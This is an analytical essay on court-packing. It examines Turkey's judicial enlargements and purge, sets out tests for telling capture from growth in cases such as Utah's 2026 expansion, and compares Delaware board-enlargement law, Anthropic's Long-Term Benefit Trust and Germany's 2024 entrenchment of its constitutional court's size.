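Hungary's governing party held two-thirds of parliament and could change the size of the Constitutional Court on its own. Turkey's governing party fell short of two-thirds in 2010, so it needed a referendum to enlarge the country's Constitutional Court and the HSYK, the council that appoints, promotes and disciplines judges. Voters approved the changes. The government then added seats to two other high courts by ordinary law, and did so again in 2014 after falling out with an ally whose followers, it believed, had taken over much of the judiciary.

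The Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had roots in political Islam, had governed since 2002 under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The Constitutional Court had a reputation as the guardian of Kemalism, the secular and nationalist ideology of the republic's founders. In 2007 it cancelled a parliamentary vote that was about to make AKP co-founder Abdullah Gül president, although he won the post later that year. In 2008 it struck down a constitutional amendment allowing headscarves in universities. It then came within one vote of banning the AKP, and took away half of its state funding instead.

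### Who filled the seats

Before the 2010 amendment, the Constitutional Court had eleven regular members and four substitutes. The president appointed all fifteen, mostly from lists of three names that other institutions drew up. The amendment raised the number of regular seats to seventeen and abolished the substitutes. *The Impact of the Compositional Change on the Decisions* (Şener, 2018), a master's thesis on the court, lists the seats before and after the change.

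| Background of the member | Regular seats before | Substitutes before | Seats from 2010 | Who chooses from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Cassation (top civil and criminal court) | 2 | 2 | 3 | President |
| Council of State (top administrative court) | 2 | 1 | 2 | President |
| Two military high courts | 2 | 0 | 2 | President |
| Court of Accounts | 1 | 0 | 2 | Parliament |
| University teachers | 1 | 0 | 3 | President |
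| Senior officials, lawyers and (from 2010) other judges and prosecutors | 3 | 1 | 4 | President |
| Nominees of the bar associations | 0 | 0 | 1 | Parliament |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 17 | |

The four sitting substitutes became full members, leaving two of the six extra seats, which parliament filled in October 2010. MERIP, a magazine on Middle Eastern affairs, took this as evidence against the charge of packing, because the substitutes had joined under the old rules that the opposition was defending.

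Şener's list of judges suggests that the amendment did more than add two newcomers. Two substitutes had retired early in 2010, so Gül had recently filled at least two of the substitute seats that the amendment made full ones. He had appointed five of the fifteen regular and substitute judges on the court that September, so at most three of the eleven regular members were his appointees. After the amendment, his five appointees and parliament's two had seven of the seventeen votes. Ordinary retirements raised this to nine, a majority, in January 2012.

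Seven votes were too few to save an ordinary law, but they offered protection on the matters that had hurt the AKP most in 2008. The package also raised the majority for banning a party or annulling a constitutional amendment from three-fifths to two-thirds, as the constitutional scholar Özbudun (2011) notes. The votes needed for a ban rose from seven of eleven to twelve of seventeen, so blocking one now took six members instead of five. Banning the AKP would therefore require at least two of the seven to vote for it, even if all ten other members supported the ban.

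The council changed more than the court did.

| Members of the council | Before 2010 | From 2010 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister of justice and undersecretary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| From the Court of Cassation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From the Council of State | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Elected by judges and prosecutors of the ordinary courts | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Elected by judges and prosecutors of the administrative courts | 0 | 3 | 0 |
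| From the Justice Academy, a training body | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chosen by the president | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Chosen by parliament | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 22 | 13 |

Before 2010 the president formally appointed the five high-court judges, but only from the two courts' own nominees. The number of substitutes on the council rose from four or five, depending on the account, to twelve.

The government could not appoint a majority of the new council. The president filled four of the fifteen added seats, and the Justice Academy, over which the justice minister had some control, filled one. Judges and prosecutors around the country elected the other ten, so whoever won that election would probably control the council.

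### From parliament to the referendum

An amendment needed at least three-fifths of parliament's 550 members, or 330 votes, and had to go to a referendum if it got fewer than two-thirds, or 367. The package received 336, which left the AKP six votes above the minimum and 31 short of avoiding a referendum. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitutional Reform Package* gives the two-thirds threshold as 376, but the ministry probably swapped two digits.

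The main opposition party, the Republican People's Party (CHP), asked the Constitutional Court to annul the package. The court therefore had to rule on its own enlargement, but unlike Venezuela's Tribunal, it did so before any new members had joined. In July 2010 it kept the new seat numbers but struck out parts of the selection rules, according to Bianet's *Constitutional Court Partially Annulled Reform Package*. One annulled provision would have let the president appoint economists, political scientists and senior executives to the council, as well as lawyers and law professors. Another would have limited each elector to voting for one candidate when choosing council members or nominees for the court.

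The one-vote rule could have changed who joined the Constitutional Court. Suppose a high court with a hundred members has to send the president three names for one seat, and its members split seventy to thirty. If each member can vote for three candidates, the majority can fill the whole list. With only one vote each, the seventy would have to split their votes among three candidates to fill it, giving each about twenty-three, so the minority's candidate would get onto the list with thirty. Any group with more than a quarter of the votes could have guaranteed itself one of the three names, so a president at odds with a high court's majority could still have found an ally there to appoint.

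The court protected the existing majorities in the high courts by striking out the rule, but its decision also helped whoever could organise the most judges in the elections to the council. Seven seats belonged to the ordinary courts. The rule would have given each elector one vote, so any group with more than an eighth of the electors could have secured a seat. Without it, each elector had seven votes, and the largest disciplined group could take all seven seats. Şener reports allegations that the Ministry of Justice influenced the first election, in October 2010, and that the winners looked like government favourites.

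The referendum took place on 12 September 2010, thirty years to the day after a military coup. Turnout was 77 per cent, and 58 per cent of voters said yes. They had to accept or reject about twenty-five amendments in a single vote. Besides enlarging the court, the amendments covered data protection, children's rights, collective bargaining and the immunity of the coup's leaders. The New York Review of Books' *Turkey Packs the Court* objected that anyone who wanted the other reforms had to accept the larger court as well, and cited Venice Commission guidance that a single vote should not combine unrelated questions.

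MERIP thought this objection had some merit. But it argued that the judicial changes might well have passed on their own, because many voters probably saw the judiciary as anti-democratic for supporting the military and closing popular parties. The limits on military courts might have failed. The only figure is for the whole package, so nobody can know how each part would have fared, and the 58 per cent is weak evidence that voters wanted more seats on the court.

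### Packing, or the end of a closed circle

The New York Review of Books called the enlargement Erdoğan's court-packing plan and compared it to Roosevelt's. Like Roosevelt, Erdoğan faced a court that kept blocking his programme. He responded by adding judges, to be chosen by a president from his own party, the AKP, and a parliament in which it held a majority.

Supporters of the reform objected to how judges rose under the old system. The Court of Cassation and the Council of State supplied five of the council's seven members, and the council decided which judges were promoted to those two courts. Both courts also nominated candidates for the Constitutional Court. MERIP called this a "self-perpetuating oligarchy of judges" who promoted people of their own outlook. Supporters argued that giving ten seats to members elected by ordinary judges would break the cycle. On the Constitutional Court,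 the five high courts' share of the seats fell from seven in eleven to nine in seventeen, and parliament gained a say for the first time. Özbudun, who also supported the package, pointed out that the president had already been appointing every member of the court.

European institutions mostly agreed with the supporters. The European Commission had complained in 2009 that the council did not represent the judiciary as a whole. The Venice Commission assessed the draft laws on the new council favourably, and in December 2010 called the council "formally a much more independent institution than its predecessor", in a passage that Şener quotes. The word "formally" limits that praise to the rules. The Venice Commission could not know how elections among judges would work in the following years.

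There is also some doubt about how hostile the old Constitutional Court was. Şener cites Hazama's study of the court's decisions from 1984 to 2007, which found that its famous defences of Kemalism were exceptions rather than a long-term pattern. Şener's own analysis of challenges to AKP laws found that judges' attachment to the Kemalist state did not predict their votes between 2002 and 2010. The AKP still had reason to care about the exceptions, because it had narrowly escaped a ban.

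Both readings can be right. A closed group ran the judiciary, and the AKP expected to benefit from opening it up. But the justice minister stayed on as chair of the council, which makes it hard to see the reform as purely about independence. Yegen (2014), in *Turkey Rolling Back the 2010 Reforms?*, cites the objection that a government seeking judicial independence would have taken the minister off the council. Özbudun thought the role had become mainly ceremonial, but the government could build on it when it wanted more control.

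### How the Constitutional Court voted afterwards

Şener collected 274 cases, decided by the court between 2002 and 2016, in which the opposition challenged AKP legislation. They contained 1,873 rulings on separate provisions and 26,689 individual votes. Şener placed each judge on two scales, one running from liberal to conservative and the other measuring attachment to the Kemalist state. Şener based the scores on other kinds of cases, so that they would not be derived from the same votes they were meant to explain.

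A judge with a given outlook was less likely to vote against the government after the amendment. The estimated chance of voting to annul a provision fell from 44.2 to 30.5 per cent for the most liberal judge and from 27.2 to 15.5 per cent for the most conservative. But the drop disappeared when Şener left out unanimous rulings, probably because the court had struck down AKP laws unanimously more often before 2010.

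The totals in the thesis also allow a rough estimate of how much the newcomers contributed to the fall in votes to annul. Across all judges, the share of votes to annul fell from 36 per cent before the amendment to 20 per cent after it. In the later period, the longer-serving judges voted to annul about 25 per cent of the time and the newer ones 16 per cent. If all the judges had voted to annul at the longer-serving judges' rate, the share would still have fallen to about 25 per cent. On this estimate, the newcomers' own votes explain less than a third of the drop.

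The rest has several possible causes. The older judges may have become more cautious, and some of the government's firmest critics among them retired. The opposition also challenged nearly twice as many provisions after 2010, so the average challenge may have been weaker. Şener concludes that the AKP packed the court successfully, but accepts that splitting the data at 2010 may exaggerate the effect, because Gül began changing the court before the amendment and continued for years afterward.

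Varol, Garoupa and Dalla Pellegrina (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Judicial Transformation in Turkey*, tested the same question on 200 randomly chosen cases from 2007 to 2014. They found that the judges' positions shifted in a conservative direction from 2010, increasingly so over time, but found no statistically significant change in case outcomes. With only 200 cases, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

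Their period also ends just as the first judges were joining under Erdoğan, who became president in 2014. In Şener's data, when the majority annulled a provision, judges who joined under President Gül voted to keep it 18 per cent of the time. The two who joined under Erdoğan did so 67 per cent of the time, though they had cast only 76 such votes.

### Hundreds of new seats on two high courts

The council that took office in late 2010 chose all the members of the Court of Cassation and three-quarters of the Council of State. An ordinary statute set the size of each court, so the AKP needed neither a special majority nor a referendum to change it. Parliament enlarged both courts twice and then shrank them.

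| Law | Court of Cassation | Council of State |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 250 | 95 |
| Law No. 6110, February 2011 | 387 | 156 |
| Law No. 6572, December 2014 | 516 | 195 |
| Law No. 6723, July 2016 | 310, falling later to 200 | 116, falling later to 90 |

The government officially attributed the enlargements to the backlog of cases. Whatever the motive, they were large enough to change who held the majority. By the formula n − 2a, a group that filled all 137 new seats on the Court of Cassation needed only 57 allies among the 250 incumbents for a majority. On the Council of State, a group that filled all 61 new seats needed 18 allies among the 95 incumbents.

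These majorities also mattered because the two courts elected five members of the council and nominated five members of the Constitutional Court. A group that controlled the council could fill the high courts, which would then elect its allies to the council. The 2010 reform had weakened this cycle by adding elected judges, but it kept the links between these bodies, so a new group could still use them.

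### The ally turns against the government

Winning an election among thousands of judges takes organisation, and the AKP had a well-organised ally in the Gülen movement, the followers of the self-exiled cleric Fethullah Gülen. The movement ran schools in Turkey and abroad. Its supporters had risen to important posts in the bureaucracy, the police and the courts during the AKP's years in power, according to Çalı and Durmuş (2018), in *Judicial Self-Government as Experimental Constitutional Politics*. The Turkish authorities later told the Venice Commission that, after the 2010 council elections, the public had come to see members of the movement as running the judiciary.

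The alliance ended in December 2013, when prosecutors pursued a corruption case involving four ministers. The government described the case as an attempt by Gülen's followers to overthrow it. It removed hundreds of police officers and tried to make investigators inform the executive before such cases became public. The council declared this reporting rule unconstitutional. Erdoğan said that giving the council so much power had been a mistake.

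In February 2014 parliament passed a law that strengthened the justice minister's control over the council and dismissed its administrative staff. The Constitutional Court struck down the most contentious provisions on 11 April, but the ruling was not retroactive, so the dismissed staff never got their jobs back. By then, twelve of the court's seventeen members had joined during Gül's presidency. If all seventeen took part, at least four of the twelve must have voted against the government. Erdoğan accused the judges of playing politics and told them to take off their robes.

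Within four months, both bodies that the AKP had enlarged in 2010 had ruled against it, possibly for different reasons. The government believed that the council's members were obeying another leader. The Constitutional Court's judges may simply have thought the law unconstitutional, as the Venice Commission hinted, according to the Hürriyet Daily News report *Venice Commission urges Turkish Constitutional Court to annul judiciary bill*. For a government counting votes, an independent judge is much like a judge loyal to a rival, but the rival's followers are more dangerous because they are likely to defect together.

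Relying on an ally probably made this worse. A government that picks each new judge itself can study the candidates one at a time. The AKP had gained much of its influence through a movement with its own leader and network, so it could lose many votes in a single quarrel. If it takes two extra seats to offset each defector, the 129 seats that parliament added to the Court of Cassation in December 2014 could make up for 64 defections.

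### Starting again

The council's next elections came in the autumn of 2014. According to Yegen, the government lobbied with dinners, promises of training abroad and higher salaries. It lost the first two rounds. In September the Court of Cassation and the Council of State, which the council had enlarged with its own appointees three years earlier, elected five members to the council, none of them a government candidate. Yegen describes two as close to the Gülen movement, two as social democrats and one as a nationalist.

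The government did better among the wider profession on 12 October, when a list it favoured won eight of the ten seats. To achieve this, it had allied with some of its old opponents, and the list included secularists, social democrats and nationalists who agreed with it about Gülen's followers but little else. The council needed twelve of its twenty-two votes to make a decision. The government could count on about seven, from the president's four appointees, the minister, the undersecretary and the Justice Academy, so it needed five of the eight members elected from its list. Yegen concluded that perhaps both sides had been wrong in 2010, because the council had become neither the AKP's agent nor a pluralist guardian of judicial independence.

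Parliament enlarged the two high courts again that December. This time, a group that filled all the new seats needed 130 allies among the 387 existing members of the Court of Cassation for a majority, and 59 among the 156 on the Council of State.

The law of July 2016 went in the opposite direction, ending the terms of nearly all the members of both courts. The council and the president then decided who would return. Parliament passed the law two weeks before a failed military coup, which the government blamed on the Gülen movement, and it took effect a week after the coup attempt. It gave the government's side far more control than adding seats, which had been useful while the incumbents were secure in their posts. With 310 places to fill, choosing 156 people was enough for a majority.

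About a third of Turkey's roughly 11,000 judges and prosecutors lost their jobs in the purge, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Composition of the Council of Judges and Prosecutors* (2024). Two members of the Constitutional Court, both appointed during Gül's presidency, went to prison. The government told the Commission that dismissing disloyal judges had been the only way to restore the rule of law. The Commission reported widespread claims that the dismissals and transfers were political, and a climate of fear among those who remained. The profession has since grown to about 25,000, so at least seven in ten members must have joined after the purge began.

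In April 2017, under a state of emergency, 51 per cent of voters approved constitutional amendments that cut the council from twenty-two members to thirteen and ended the election of members by judges. The amendments also abolished the military courts, which reduced the Constitutional Court from seventeen members to fifteen. The president now chooses four of the council's members and appoints the minister and undersecretary, who hold two more seats, for a total of six, one short of a majority. Parliament elects the other seven, and a party with three-fifths of parliament's seats can choose them all. The Venice Commission called this arrangement "extremely problematic" in 2017 because the president could now also lead a political party. In May 2025, about ten hours after parliament elected five members, the CHP asked the Constitutional Court to annul the vote, Turkish Minute reported.

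*Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (Garoupa and Spruk, 2024) examines which of these changes weakened judicial independence. It uses the same method as the later study of Venezuela, comparing Turkey with a mix of Mediterranean countries on six expert ratings of judicial independence from 1987 to 2021. Turkey's ratings fell relative to the mix's after the 2010 referendum and did not recover. The 2017 referendum had no statistically significant effect of its own.

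Their dating fits the view that the 2010 enlargement was the turning point. But the gap after 2010 also covers the 2014 reassignments and the 2016 purge, and the method cannot separate their effects from that of the added seats. The result for 2017 may be weak only because the judges had little independence left to lose by then.

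## How to tell capture from ordinary growth

Turkey's 2010 reform opened up a closed judiciary and also helped the party that proposed it. Many enlargements have a respectable reason and also benefit the people who propose them. Banning all enlargements would prevent packing, but it would also keep every institution at the size its founders happened to choose.

The US Supreme Court began in 1789 with six seats. Its justices also travelled to hear cases in regional circuits, so Congress added seats in 1807, 1837 and 1863 as the country grew. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri don't count these increases as packing, because they followed the admission of new states and had little to do with the needs of a sitting president. Other changes were more political. In 1801 an outgoing Congress cut the Court to five seats, which would have denied the next president, Thomas Jefferson, an appointment.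 Jefferson's supporters repealed the cut a year later. In 1866 Congress shrank the Court again, which kept President Andrew Johnson from filling vacancies. The number has been nine since 1869.

### What to ask about an enlargement

The constitutional scholar Daly (2022), in *"Good" Court-Packing?*, suggests weighing a plan's democratic context, its stated purpose, the alternatives, the openness of the process and the risk that the next government will do the same. Daly does not offer these factors as a checklist. *"Good" Court-Packing Interrogated*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, replies that each factor is a spectrum on which people will place the same country differently. The democratic context is especially hard to agree on, since the two sides often disagree about whether democracy is in danger at all.

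Some narrower questions are easier to answer from public records:

- Does the stated need explain this many seats on this particular body?
- Was the body about to decide something that the enlarger expected to lose?
- Who fills the new seats?
- Does the change wait until after the next election?
- Did the opposition agree to it?

A heavy workload better justifies new seats on a court that works in panels, because more judges let it hear more cases at once. On a court where every judge hears every case, new judges can share the writing, but each is also another person to consult. The timing of an enlargement is weaker evidence of capture, because a busy court nearly always has some case pending that matters to the government.

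If new seats could be filled only after the next election, the party adding them could not be sure of filling them itself. The US Constitution has a similar rule for congressional pay, which can change only after the next election to the House. None of Daly's headings covers such a delay. It would make a body that really needs more members wait for them, and a party that is confident of winning again would lose very little by waiting.

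The opposition's agreement is probably the most convincing evidence of an honest purpose, since opponents have the best reason to look for a trick. But requiring their agreement lets them block growth the body needs. Giving them an equal share of the appointments may work better, because the government then gains no advantage, whatever its motive.

### Roosevelt's plan of 1937

President Roosevelt's plan fails all of these tests. His stated reason was inefficiency, but the bill would have let elderly justices stay and vote, so it was poorly suited to fixing slowness among them. He announced it on 5 February 1937, and within a week the Court was hearing arguments about the National Labor Relations Act, a central New Deal law. Roosevelt would have nominated the new justices, and his party held about three-quarters of the Senate, which confirms them. Three of the nine sitting justices generally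 voted to uphold New Deal laws, so adding four of the six possible new seats would have given him a majority.

Roosevelt had just won re-election by a landslide, but he had not campaigned on enlarging the Court, and his plan would have taken effect immediately. Despite his victory, the Senate voted 70 to 20 in July to send the plan back to committee, with much of his own party against it.

Even so, Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri find it hard to argue that Roosevelt meant to install an authoritarian government. They think he wanted to remove legal obstacles to a larger federal government, a stronger presidency and his economic policies. The tests can show that a government is trying to capture a court but not what it wants the court for.

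### Utah's two new seats

In 2026 Utah raised its Supreme Court from five justices to seven. Republican lawmakers passed the bill in only nine working days, according to KUER's *2 more justices* (2026), and Governor Spencer Cox signed it on 31 January. Deseret News (2026) reported that the House vote was 57 to 18 and that no state had enlarged its supreme court since 2016.

Supporters said Utah's courts needed more judges because population and caseloads were growing. The bill also raised the Court of Appeals from seven judges to nine and added three district judges, according to The Daily Universe (2026). The Utah State Bar supported the lower-court judges but called the two Supreme Court seats unnecessary, The Daily Utah Chronicle (2026) reported. That distinction is sensible because more trial judges and appeal panels can hear more cases, whereas the Supreme Court's justices normally sit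 together. The judiciary had not asked for the extra justices, and the news agency AP quoted legal experts who thought the additional justices might slow the court down.

The timing looks more like capture. The ACLU of Utah's *SB134 (Court Amendments)* (2026) lists recent rulings against the Legislature on redistricting, abortion and public unions. According to AP, the Legislature asked the court to overturn a redistricting ruling the week before Cox signed the bill. That ruling gave Democrats a strong chance of winning one of Utah's four congressional seats, all of which Republicans held.

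Utah House Democrats (2026) said that every Democrat in the House voted against the bill. It took effect before the November elections, either immediately, because more than two-thirds of each chamber had approved it, as KUER reports, or on 6 May, according to The Daily Utah Chronicle. A delay might not have mattered much, because Republicans have held the governorship since 1985. Republican governors had therefore chosen the incumbents too, and the dispute seems to have been more between the Legislature and the court than between the parties.

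In June Governor Cox made two picks for the expanded Utah Supreme Court, a prosecutor and a senior attorney for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (Daily Herald, 2026, *Cox makes 2 picks to fill expanded Utah Supreme Court*). In August he added Mike Menssen, a civil litigator, and Matthew Bell, a district judge (Gehrke, 2026, *Gov. Cox completes overhaul of Utah Supreme Court with last two nominees*). Both emphasised limits on judicial power and originalism, the view that judges should follow a constitution's original meaning (Higgins, 2026, *As Utah Supreme Court grows, Cox picks Bell and Menssen stress originalism*). The Senate confirmed them almost unanimously on 16 September, and by then Cox had appointed more justices than any other governor in Utah's history (Gehrke, 2026, *The Republican overhaul of Utah's Supreme Court is complete*).

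Cox filled four of the seven seats in 2026, two that the law had added and two that departing justices had left. If those justices had tended to rule against the Legislature, replacing them helped the Legislature more than adding the new seats did.

The accusation of packing is reasonable, given the weak reason for the two Supreme Court seats, the pending redistricting case and the Democrats' united opposition. The near-unanimous confirmations count slightly against it, though senators can confirm a nominee even if they think the seat should not exist. The bench was complete only in September, so the justices have had little time to show whether they will defer to the Legislature.

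### Adding seats to repair a packed court

Some people defend enlargement as a way to undo an earlier packing. If packed judges have secure tenure and a new government must leave them alone, the first government to break the rules keeps its advantage for years. Daly quotes the political scientist Thomas Keck, who argues that a regime can't credibly appeal to judicial independence when its successors try to unpack courts it packed with partisans.

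In the United States, this argument grew out of disputes over two Supreme Court vacancies. In 2016 Senate Republicans refused to consider President Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, because it was an election year. In 2020 they confirmed Amy Coney Barrett about a week before an election. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller concluded that Democrats had to "fight fire with fire" by adding seats. The legal scholar Joshua Braver replied that this would give Republicans a strong incentive to add more when they returned to power. A commission appointed by President Biden reported "profound disagreement" on the question in December 2021 and made no recommendation.

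Daly uses Argentina as evidence. After military rule ended in 1983, the dictatorship's judges resigned, and President Raúl Alfonsín replaced them with respected, fairly independent ones. He had opposition support, but he relied on informal pressure instead of impeachment and never properly explained why the case was exceptional. The new court protected civil liberties and sometimes ruled against him. His successor, Carlos Menem, enlarged the court, asking why he should be the only president in fifty years without one of his own. Menem's court reversed many of its predecessor's rulings, and Daly suggests that the repeated upheavals made it harder for later judges to build on earlier decisions.

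Daly thinks a more open process in 1983 might have made the next packing harder, but concedes that it could have happened anyway. Argentine presidents had been remaking the court since 1947, so Argentina's experience doesn't tell us how a first repair would turn out in a country without that habit. To discourage repetition, Oren Tamir proposes that reformers openly admit to breaking a norm while insisting that it still matters. A more practical proposal would make all 179 federal appeals judges associate justices and draw panels of nine by lot, usually every two weeks, so that no president could gain much from a few appointments.

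A government can also repair a court without taking control of it. Suppose six of nine judges on a packed court vote together. If a new government adds four loyalists, it can win by seven votes to six with the help of the other three judges. If a neutral commission chooses the four instead, the packed group still falls from six of nine to six of thirteen, but the new government doesn't get a reliable bloc of its own. A government that claims to be repairing a court should therefore be willing to let someone else fill the seats. (A government that can replace judges, as Hungary's did in 2026, may not need extra seats at all, but it faces the same question about who chooses the replacements.)

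### Does packing go with democratic decline?

Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri compared Argentina under Menem with Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro. They used interviews, rulings, memoirs and press reports to work out what each government wanted before it packed the court. They call packing "policy-driven" if it is meant to get particular policies past the judges, and "regime-driven" if it is meant to help replace democracy.

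Menem wanted quick free-market reforms. He appointed six of the nine justices, four to seats added in 1990 and two to replace justices who had resigned. In December 1990 the court upheld a decree that turned most bank deposits into ten-year government bonds. But in 1999 it refused to let Menem run for a third consecutive term, even though his government put heavy pressure on the chief justice, a personal friend. Two democracy indices from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate countries' institutions, stayed roughly level throughout his presidency. In Venezuela, by contrast, the packed court helped the government as democracy collapsed.

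The comparison shows that a country can pack its highest court without ceasing to be a democracy. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose two contrasting cases. It also can't separate the effect of packing from the effect of the leader, because a president who intends to dismantle democracy will probably attack the press and elections too, and democracy might decline even if the court stayed the same size. Motives are also hard to establish. Some of the evidence on Argentina comes from interviews with Menem's former officials about thirty years later, and they had reason to prefer the economic explanation. The researchers say that scholars still need explicit criteria for telling the two types apart.

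A larger comparison could use V-Dem's indicator of court packing, documented in *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025). Experts rate how far a government added judgeships in a given year for political reasons rather than for reasons such as a growing caseload. The rating covers far more countries than anyone could study in depth, but the experts have to judge the government's motive, which is what is in dispute. As with the expert ratings of Venezuela, a rater's view of the country's wider decline may also affect the score, which would exaggerate any correlation. *When Do Courts Resist?* also points out that indicators like this one record attacks on courts but not whether the judges resisted.

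### The test in Delaware company law

Shareholders elect a company's directors, but the directors can often add seats to their own board and fill them. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have had to decide disputes over such additions case by case.

In December 1987 Blasius Industries, which owned about 9 per cent of the mining company Atlas, asked the other shareholders to enlarge Atlas's board from seven to fifteen and elect eight Blasius nominees. Eight was the fewest that could outvote the seven incumbents, and Atlas's charter capped the board at fifteen. The next day the board held an emergency meeting by telephone, raised its own size to nine and appointed two new directors. That left six seats under the cap, so even if Blasius won them all, the nine sitting directors could outvote its nominees.

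In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation* (1988), Chancellor Allen voided the appointment of two new Atlas directors because he concluded that the board had enlarged itself mainly to stop shareholders from electing a new majority. The board's next regular meeting was only a week away, but it had met early because its lawyer feared that a court might forbid the enlargement. Allen accepted that the board had acted in good faith and without selfish motives, and the directors had a respectable case for enlarging it. Blasius wanted Atlas to borrow heavily and pay out cash to shareholders, which Atlas's bankers later warned could bankrupt the company. Both new directors were well qualified, and the chief executive had been in touch with one of them about a seat since 1986.

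Allen's reason was that directors are the shareholders' agents. They can decide how to run the business, but they can't decide whether the shareholders may replace them, even if they honestly believe the shareholders are about to make a mistake. Allen stopped short of banning every such act and required a "compelling justification" instead. An enlargement that only happened to affect a vote would probably have survived. (Blasius narrowly lost the shareholder vote anyway.)

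The Delaware Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a smaller threat in 2003. MM Companies was about to win two of the five seats on the board of Liquid Audio, a digital music company. A month before the election, the board added two seats and filled them. MM won its two seats, but they were now two of seven. The directors had feared that colleagues might resign rather than work with MM's nominees. One resignation would have produced a two-to-two tie, and two would have given MM control.

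The trial court allowed the board to add seats because shareholders could still elect the same people. Justice Holland (2003) reversed that decision in *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc.* The board's general power to add seats was valid, but it had used that power just before a contested election, mainly to make the shareholders' votes count for less. The court didn't require proof that the enlargement had kept MM from winning seats or taking control.

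The most recent major case, *Coster v. UIP*, involved new shares instead of new seats. Marion Coster owned half of a real estate company and was deadlocked with the other side over electing directors. The board sold new shares, which reduced Coster's stake to less than half and broke the deadlock. In 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the sale and combined three earlier standards of review into one, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights* (2023). CCH's *Corporate and commercial case law 2023 in review* sets out the test. The board must face a real threat to an important corporate interest, and its motives must be neither selfish nor disloyal. Its response must be reasonable in relation to the threat and must not coerce shareholders or take away their effective choice.

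Under the new test, Delaware judges still ask whether a board changed its rules on a "clear day", when no contest was in sight. In a later case described in Potter Anderson's *2023 Year in Review*, directors had rewritten the rules for nominating candidates after one challenge to the board and under threat of another, so the court examined the change more strictly.

Much of this would carry over to public bodies, especially the idea that using a lawful power can be invalid if the purpose is to defeat a vote. But it works in Delaware partly because an outside court decides the case, whereas Venezuela's Tribunal had to judge its own enlargement. It is also clearer whom directors serve than whom legislators serve when they enlarge a court, because legislators can claim to act for the voters who elected them.

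### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the Delaware company that develops the Claude AI models, lets an outside body elect some of its directors. This body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a growing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The number rises with time and funding and was to reach a majority within four years, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company.

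Whether the Trust has a majority depends on the total number of seats as well as the number it fills. Suppose it has the right to elect three directors on a board of five. If the company adds two seats and lets other shareholders fill them, the Trust elects only three of seven. If it instead had the right to elect a majority, it would elect four. In its description, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority, but how far that promise protects the Trust against added seats would depend on the wording of the company's charter.

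Delaware law lets a company fix the number of directors in its charter or leave it to the bylaws. Changing the charter normally takes both a board resolution and a shareholder vote. Bylaws are easier to change, and many companies let the board amend them alone. Anthropic created the Trust's shares by amending its charter, but it doesn't specify in its public description of the Trust which document sets the size of the board.

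If the directors added seats just before the Trust was due to gain its majority, the trustees could argue in court, as MM did, that the board was trying to weaken their votes. Once the trustees had elected a majority, they would have less need to go to court, because their directors could vote against the enlargement.

Shareholders pose a different risk because, according to Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of them can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic also says that the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. The *Blasius* rule would probably not help the trustees much against such a vote, because it protects shareholders only from directors.

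## What is gained by writing the number into a constitution

Who must agree to add a seat to a Delaware company's board depends on whether the board's size is set in the charter or the bylaws. Countries have more options for where to set the number of judges on a court.

| Where the number is | Who must agree to change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A simple majority of the legislature, and often a president who can veto | The nine seats on the US Supreme Court |
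| Statute with a special majority | A larger share of the same legislature | Venezuela's organic laws, on the stricter reading |
| Constitutional clause | Whoever can amend the constitution, often two-thirds of parliament | Hungary's eleven constitutional judges in 2010 |
| Constitutional clause that also needs a second body's consent | Parliament, plus another chamber, the voters or a region | Germany's sixteen constitutional judges since 2024 |

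Writing the number of members into a constitution adds protection only if changing it then requires the consent of people who might refuse. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, so a single election in 2010 gave the governing parties every vote they needed to amend the constitution. A statute that required a two-thirds vote to change the number would have given the same protection. Requiring a second body's consent adds the most protection when different people choose that body at a different time. A referendum can also provide a check, although Turkey's voters approved a larger court in 2010 as part of a package with many other reforms.

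Perry (2015) reports in *Entrenching and Undercutting* that the legal scholar Nick Barber counts both a larger majority and an outside body's consent as ways of widening the group that has to agree to a change. A constitution can also require a delay, which suits rules that politicians might change in a panic. But a government that enlarges a court usually acts deliberately, so a delay would probably help only if it lasted past the next election.

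### Germany's amendment of December 2024

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down laws that conflict with the constitution, the Basic Law. For seventy-five years the Basic Law specified little about the court's membership. It required the Bundestag, the elected lower house, to choose half of the judges and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, the other half. An ordinary statute set the number of judges and the length of their terms.

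The amendment, set out in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024), moved several of these rules into the Basic Law:

- The court has two senates (permanent panels) of eight judges each, or sixteen judges in all.
- Each chamber elects half of the judges in each senate.
- Judges serve for twelve years, or until the end of the month in which they turn sixty-eight if that comes sooner.
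- Nobody can serve a second term.
- Judges whose terms have ended stay on until their successors' appointment.

Changing any of this now takes two-thirds of the Bundestag's members and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. The Bundesrat has sixty-nine votes, so an amendment needs forty-six, and state governments with twenty-four can block it. The states hold their elections at different times, which makes it hard for one party to win both majorities in a single landslide.

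The rule about each senate also closed a gap. The Basic Law had required an equal split between the Bundestag's and the Bundesrat's judges only across the court as a whole, so an ordinary statute could have put all the Bundestag's judges in one senate and all the Bundesrat's in the other. Because each senate acts as the Constitutional Court in its own cases, a party that controlled one chamber's choices could then have controlled a whole field of constitutional law without adding a seat.

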